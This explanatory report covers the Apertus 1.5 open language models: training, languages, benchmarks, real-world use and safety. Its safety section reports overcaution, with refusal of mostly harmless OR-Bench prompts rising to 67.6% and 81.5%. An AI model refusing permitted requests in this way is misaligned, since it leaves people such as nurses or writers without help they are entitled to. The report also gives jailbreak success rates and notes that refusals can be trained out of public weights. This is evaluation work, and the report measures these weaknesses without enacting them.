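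Only the 8B model went through the Charter stage before release. The team skipped the stage for the 70B because it made the model worse at maths. The cause later turned out to be a mismatch in the settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. After this was fixed, the stage improved the 70B's Charter alignment by only 2.4%, whereas the preceding DPO training had added 21.3 points, so skipping it probably matters little.

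The team retested version 1.0 alongside 1.5, and some of the older model's scores differ from those in the first report. PolygloToxicityPrompts measures how often a model writes toxic continuations of texts in several languages. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm.

| Test | 1.0 8B | 1.5 8B | 1.0 70B | 1.5 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
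| BBQ (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
| ToxiGen (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |
| PolygloToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| WMDP (share correct) | 51.4 | 53.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

The largest gains are on BBQ and ToxiGen, two tests the team consulted while tuning the model. Results on the tests it held back are a better guide, and they are mixed. The 70B improved only slightly on HarmBench, and both models now produce toxic continuations almost twice as often, though still rarely. The 8B complies with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of jailbreaks. Attacks that use images succeed 38.0% of the time on the 8B and 28.5% on the 70B, compared with 18.0% on Google's Gemma 4 12B.

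Version 1.5 also refuses many harmless requests. The team measured this with the hard part of OR-Bench, a set of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. The 70B model refused 2.9% of them after the first step of post-training and 67.6% by the end. The 8B model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the exact rates. A nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist writing about a poisoning may find the new version less useful.

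Some of the new caution is welcome. The 70B now declines to answer 87.9% of questions about things that do not exist, up from 61.5%, and Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland’s updated AI model* describes a similar pattern of "honest refusal". However, the 70B also gives false answers to 59.6% of short factual questions about real things, up from 54.0%.

### Should the weights be public?

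Anyone with a model's weights can train it further and remove its refusals. For this reason, and because they feared that heavy safety training would make the model less useful, the developers of Apertus 1.0 did not try to make it resist jailbreaks. They left that to the organisations that deploy it, which can filter questions and answers. Their own precautions focused on the information the model learned in the first place, since retraining cannot extract what it never learned.

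This reasoning holds for a skilled attacker with a copy of the weights, but most people use Apertus as a chatbot on someone else's server, where they can type a jailbreak but cannot retrain the model. Built-in resistance matters for these users, and it is achievable in a model with public weights. EuroLLM and Qwen also publish their weights, and HarmBench attempts succeed against the small Qwen3.5 9B only 1.6% of the time. Leaving safeguards to deployers suits a telecommunications company better than a village administration.

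Xu and colleagues write that the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its alignment. But the Apertus team wants each release to be more capable, which would weaken this defence. If the team discovers a danger, it can improve the next release but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

One argument for releasing Apertus openly is that criminals gain little from it at present, because more capable open-weight models are free to download. Defenders can use it too. Ibrahim (2026), in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web*, reports that open models could help protect against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities.

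Because Apertus is open, outsiders can also do safety research on it that they could not do on a closed model. Apertus Claritas, a public platform launched with version 1.5, collects studies of the model's inner workings. In one study, researchers could detect from the 8B model's internal activity that it was about to get stuck repeating itself, before the repetition appeared in the text. Researchers can also use the intermediate checkpoints to look for the point in training when an unsafe behaviour first appears.

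These benefits and the risks both grow with the model's abilities. For version 1.5, the team added offensive hacking and child sexual abuse to the topics it tests manually, gave independent testers early access, and let them examine copies with the refusals removed. A single serious finding can block a release. Such tests suit a model whose refusals anyone can remove, but the criteria are secret, so the public has to trust the team's verdict.

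## How capable is Apertus, and who uses it?

Apertus 1.5 compares well with other fully open models at 8B and less well at 70B. The best open-weight models of similar size beat both Apertus models on most tests. Apertus is strongest in languages and, since version 1.5, in following instructions. It is weakest in maths and code. Its known uses include translation for a Swiss canton and a chatbot about Zurich's city services.

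### The training run

Both sizes of Apertus are dense transformers, meaning that they use every weight to process every token. A transformer passes text through layers, 32 in the 8B model and 80 in the 70B, and each layer updates the model's representation of each token using the tokens before it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and later extended the run to 15 trillion, using up to 4,096 chips.

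The Apertus team divided pretraining into five stages, with the quality of the data rising over time. The first stage used broad web text with some code and very little maths. By the fourth, the team kept only the best-rated 10% of web pages in the major languages other than English, down from 33% at the start. In the fifth, it added Wikipedia, translated texts and example tasks, and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Models usually improve sharply at this point, so developers save their best data for it.

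Two technical changes helped most. One is xIELU, a new activation function. An activation function transforms the numbers inside each layer, and without one a stack of layers could compute nothing more complicated than a single layer can. xIELU treats positive and negative numbers differently:

$$\text{xIELU}(x)=\frac{x}{2}+\begin{cases}\alpha_p\,x^2 & (x>0)\\ \alpha_n\,(e^x-x-1) & (x\le 0)\end{cases}$$

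The model learns separate values of α for each layer. Squared ReLU, an older function, turns every negative number into zero and so discards information that xIELU keeps.

The other change is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. Standard optimisers such as Adam average the adjustments computed from recent batches of text. AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average, so that older batches still affect the weights. Apertus was the first language model of its size to use AdEMAMix.

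The team tested each change on models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. The loss (lower is better) was 2.037 with a standard design, 2.002 with AdEMAMix and 1.997 with xIELU. A 3B model that combined these and several smaller changes matched the standard model's final loss with 30–40% fewer tokens. The team then repeated the early part of two OLMo 2 models' training on the same data. Its recipe needed 46% fewer tokens at 1B but only 30% fewer at 7B. The saving may have been smaller still at 70B if it keeps shrinking as models grow, but nobody has made that comparison.

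Late in training, the team tried to save computing time by switching to FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Training became about 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss rose abruptly, so the team went back to an earlier copy of the weights and continued in 16 bits.

### How many languages?

The pretraining data contains 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Post-training covered 149 languages, and the team's tests covered 94. For more than 1,600 languages, training included some web text but no example conversations, and for most of them nobody has measured how well Apertus works. The team kept the languages in roughly the same proportions as on the web, so the rarest contribute very little text.

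The team also chose a tokenizer that suits many languages, the one from Mistral's Nemo model. Tokenizers tend to cut text in less common languages into more pieces, which makes it slower and more expensive to process. Of the four tokenizers that the team compared in 55 languages, Nemo's had the smallest differences between languages.

Romansh is the clearest success. For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues added 30,000 examples of translation from German. They scored the results with ChrF, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters it shares with a human one. The 8B model rose from 56.0 to 65.7 in Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form, and by 10 to 16 points in five regional varieties. Google's much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 49.3 in Rumantsch Grischun and less in the others. Bilingual raters from the team and its professional contacts also judged the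 models' output without knowing which model had written it. For Sursilvan, one of the regional varieties, they gave the new 8B model 77% and EuroLLM 22B 3.5%. Swiss German remains poor, at 34% for the Bernese dialect and 28% for that of St. Gallen.

Translation into some other languages got worse. The 8B model's ChrF score for translation from English fell from 60.2 to 47.5 in Filipino, from 46.5 to 40.0 in Urdu, and from 54.9 to 8.2 in Serbian. The Serbian score may have dropped so far simply because the new model writes Serbian in the Latin alphabet, which shares almost no characters with the Cyrillic of the human translation.

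Xu and colleagues now consider the 8B model a better fit for translation than the 70B. They cite a collection of 911 very hard texts, on which the 8B succeeded 1.32% of the time (about 12 texts) and the 70B 0.66% (about 6). These successes are too few to establish which model translates better.

### Scores at launch and early criticism

In September 2025, Apertus 70B led the fully open models on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages. It scored 58.2, compared with 71.9 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It trailed Llama by more on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge (69.6 against 87.5), and on MATH, a set of competition math problems (30.8 against 60.3). OLMo 2, a fully open model half the size of Apertus, scored higher than Apertus on both MMLU and MATH.

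Some early users called Apertus unusable. *Apertus tested*, by the German technology publisher heise, reports an error that may help explain why. When heise asked about its own magazines, Apertus described *c't* and *iX* as weeklies, but *c't* appears every two weeks and *iX* monthly.

Defenders replied that the critics had judged Apertus as a finished chatbot. Liip (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI runs its models inside proprietary software that improves the answers, so users never use the model on its own. This is a fair defence against complaints about missing features such as web search, but it does not explain the benchmark results, because Llama and OLMo were also tested without such software.

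### Why version 1.0 fell short

The learning rate for the 70B model was probably too low, which would have kept the model from learning all it could from its data. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected this in 2025 because the 70B did not show the usual sharp improvement in the last stage of pretraining. They did not have time in their schedule to find the right rate for an optimiser that was new at this scale. Xu and colleagues doubled the rate for version 1.5 and got better results.

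Version 1.0 was also trained on little maths. Maths datasets made up about 0.4% of the tokens prepared for the first stage and at most about 3% in later stages. In version 1.5, they made up 7.6% of the text-only data in the first two stages and 20% in the third. The 70B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, rose from 54.0 to 70.7 before any post-training.

Version 1.5 added reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, which brought a further gain. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the finished 70B model of version 1.0 scored 34.4. Version 1.5 scored 44.2 after learning from example conversations, 56.2 after reinforcement learning and 63.2 after preference training. Reinforcement learning accounts for about 12 of the 29 points gained between the two versions.

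The data restrictions explain less. Honouring opt-outs barely reduced performance in the team's experiments with small models, though licence filtering in post-training sharply lowered the MMLU score in one test. A shortage of computing power can't explain why Apertus lost to OLMo 2 either, since OLMo 2 is about half the size and needs only about half as many operations per token.

A shortage of computing power held back version 1.5. The team stopped training the 70B model after 2 trillion tokens, half the planned number, to free chips for the next Apertus model. Only about 1.1 trillion of those tokens were plain text, and the rest came from images, audio and their captions or transcripts. The team also had to discard its first training run of the 8B model. The learning rate had been too high, and the launch scripts had missed the best English web text, maths and code because the files were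 scattered across researchers' personal folders.

### Version 1.5 against other open models

Xu and colleagues retested version 1.0 and compared the new 70B model with its peers, all with thinking mode switched off. OLMo 3.1 and K2-V2 are fully open, and the last three models are open-weight. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, HumanEval of programming tasks, and IFEval of instructions chosen so that a program can check whether the model followed them. Global-MMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, and SwitzerlandQA is the team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland. Higher scores are better.

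| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| GPQA | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| MATH | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 59.9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| HumanEval | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| IFEval | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
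| Global-MMLU | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |
| SwitzerlandQA | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

The new 70B model improves on the old one in every row of the table, and its MATH score has almost doubled. Llama 3.3, the comparison model in September 2025, is still ahead in every row, and OLMo 3.1 is better at academic knowledge, maths and code with less than half the weights. K2-V2 beats Apertus on everything except IFEval, where K2-V2's score is so low that the test set-up may be at fault. American and Chinese models also outperform Apertus on knowledge of Switzerland. The gap between Apertus and the newest open models is probably larger than the table shows, since the team was already using a later Qwen model, version 3.6, to write some of its training data.

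The 8B model does better against its peers. It has the highest MMLU score among fully open models of its class (70.5) and beats even Qwen3.5 9B on IFEval, by 87.1 to 84.3, though the team consulted IFEval during development, which may have inflated the result. Qwen scores much higher on MMLU (83.7) and on MATH (71.4 against 41.2). On its homepage, the Swiss AI Initiative calls Apertus "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale". The team's own figures support this claim for the 8B when it is compared with fully open models, but make it hard to defend for the 70B.

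IFEval scores for version 1.0 differ by source. Liip quotes 44%, the first technical report 75% and the second 65.1% for the 70B. Test settings can change such scores considerably, so only figures from the same table are comparable.

Thinking mode raises the 8B's score on MATH-500 from 51.2 to 71.4, but Apertus still does poorly on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the 70B scores 27.9% with thinking switched on, while OLMo 3 7B, a tenth of its size, scores 74.2%. Apertus also cannot call external tools, such as a search engine, in thinking mode. This is a handicap for AI agents, which have to alternate between planning and acting, and Ibrahim lists agentic tasks among the model's weaknesses.

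Image input works best for documents. On DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned pages, the 8B answers 84.8% correctly, more than the fully open Molmo2 8B (69.1%) but less than Qwen3-VL 8B (95.7%). Apertus turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into a single token. Processing images this way takes little compute but blurs small print, which Xu and colleagues think is why Apertus trails other models at reading text in images. In speech recognition, the 8B gets 16% of words wrong in German, 22% in French and 8% in Italian. Qwen2.5-Omni, an open-weight model of similar size, makes fewer errors in all three.

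The 70B model is hardly better than the 8B at handling images and sound, and it scores lower on IFBench, a test of following instructions (25.7 against 35.3). An organisation with modest hardware may therefore lose little by choosing the smaller model.

### A test on a Zurich chatbot

Liip runs a chatbot, ZüriCityGPT, that answers questions from the official website of the city of Zurich. The main version uses an OpenAI model, and a second version uses Apertus 70B. Both search the site for relevant passages and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Liip's software grades every answer from 1 to 6 and counts those above 2 as acceptable and those above 3 as good. It also scores faithfulness, meaning how closely an answer sticks to the retrieved passages. Both versions got a new model in July 2026, and Liip compared the results from real users.

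| Model | Answers | Acceptable | Good | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 1,466 | 91.5% | 40.2% | 0.53 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 287 | 87.1% | 59.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,935 | 98.7% | 70.3% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 216 | 99.1% | 86.6% | 0.84 |

Apertus has improved a lot but has not caught up with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Its share of acceptable answers fell because it now responds more often that it cannot find the information. When asked for the mayor's name, version 1.0 gave the previous mayor's, while version 1.5 replied that the documents did not contain the name.

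Retrieval, as well as the language model, contributes to the gap. The Apertus version uses different, open software to find passages, and for the question about Zurich's population this software ranked statistics from 2010–2013 above current ones. It is also poor at matching English questions to German pages. When Liip asked how old the city was, Apertus scored 6 in German and 2 in English. Liip gives Apertus 16,000 tokens of retrieved text and Luna 32,000, because Apertus costs about four times as much per token. The retrieved text for an Apertus answer still costs about twice as much.

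Liip concludes that the two systems are now equally good on most questions, based on a second test in which one person asked both the same 20 questions. Luna did better on six and Apertus on two, and they tied on twelve. Luna averaged 5.15 and Apertus 4.70. But five of the questions were about the chatbot itself, such as whether it spoke English. On the 15 about Zurich, Luna averaged 5.40 and Apertus 4.53, a gap almost twice as large as the overall one. In another comparison, using 25 questions from real users, 92% of Luna's answers were good, compared with 76% of Apertus's.

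The samples are small, and in the real-traffic figures the two systems answered questions from different people. Liip calls the post a practical report, not a scientific benchmark. Two people from the Apertus project, including Lavrovsky, reviewed a draft of it.

### Who uses Apertus

Ibrahim reports that by September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivative models.

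Download counts are a poor measure of use. An automated system may download the model again each time it starts, and a student's download counts as much as a hospital's. The figure also leaves out people who use Apertus through a provider such as Swisscom, where one downloaded copy can serve thousands. The number of deployments is more informative, but it does not show how many people rely on them or whether they replaced another model.

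The Swiss AI Initiative announced in March 2026 that the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino had adapted Apertus for its in-house translation. Translation is one of the model's strengths. One of Ibrahim's examples is MeditronFO, a medical framework that builds on Apertus. Singapore's SEA-LION project adapted Apertus and other models to several Southeast Asian languages without the Swiss team's involvement. Lavrovsky sees this as confirmation that Apertus works as a foundation for others, though SEA-LION also uses other models and so does not depend on Apertus.

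The Apertus team has had little direct evidence of what ordinary users think of the model's answers, because organisations that run it on their own servers do not have to report back. Feedback volunteered by users of Proton's Lumo should help.
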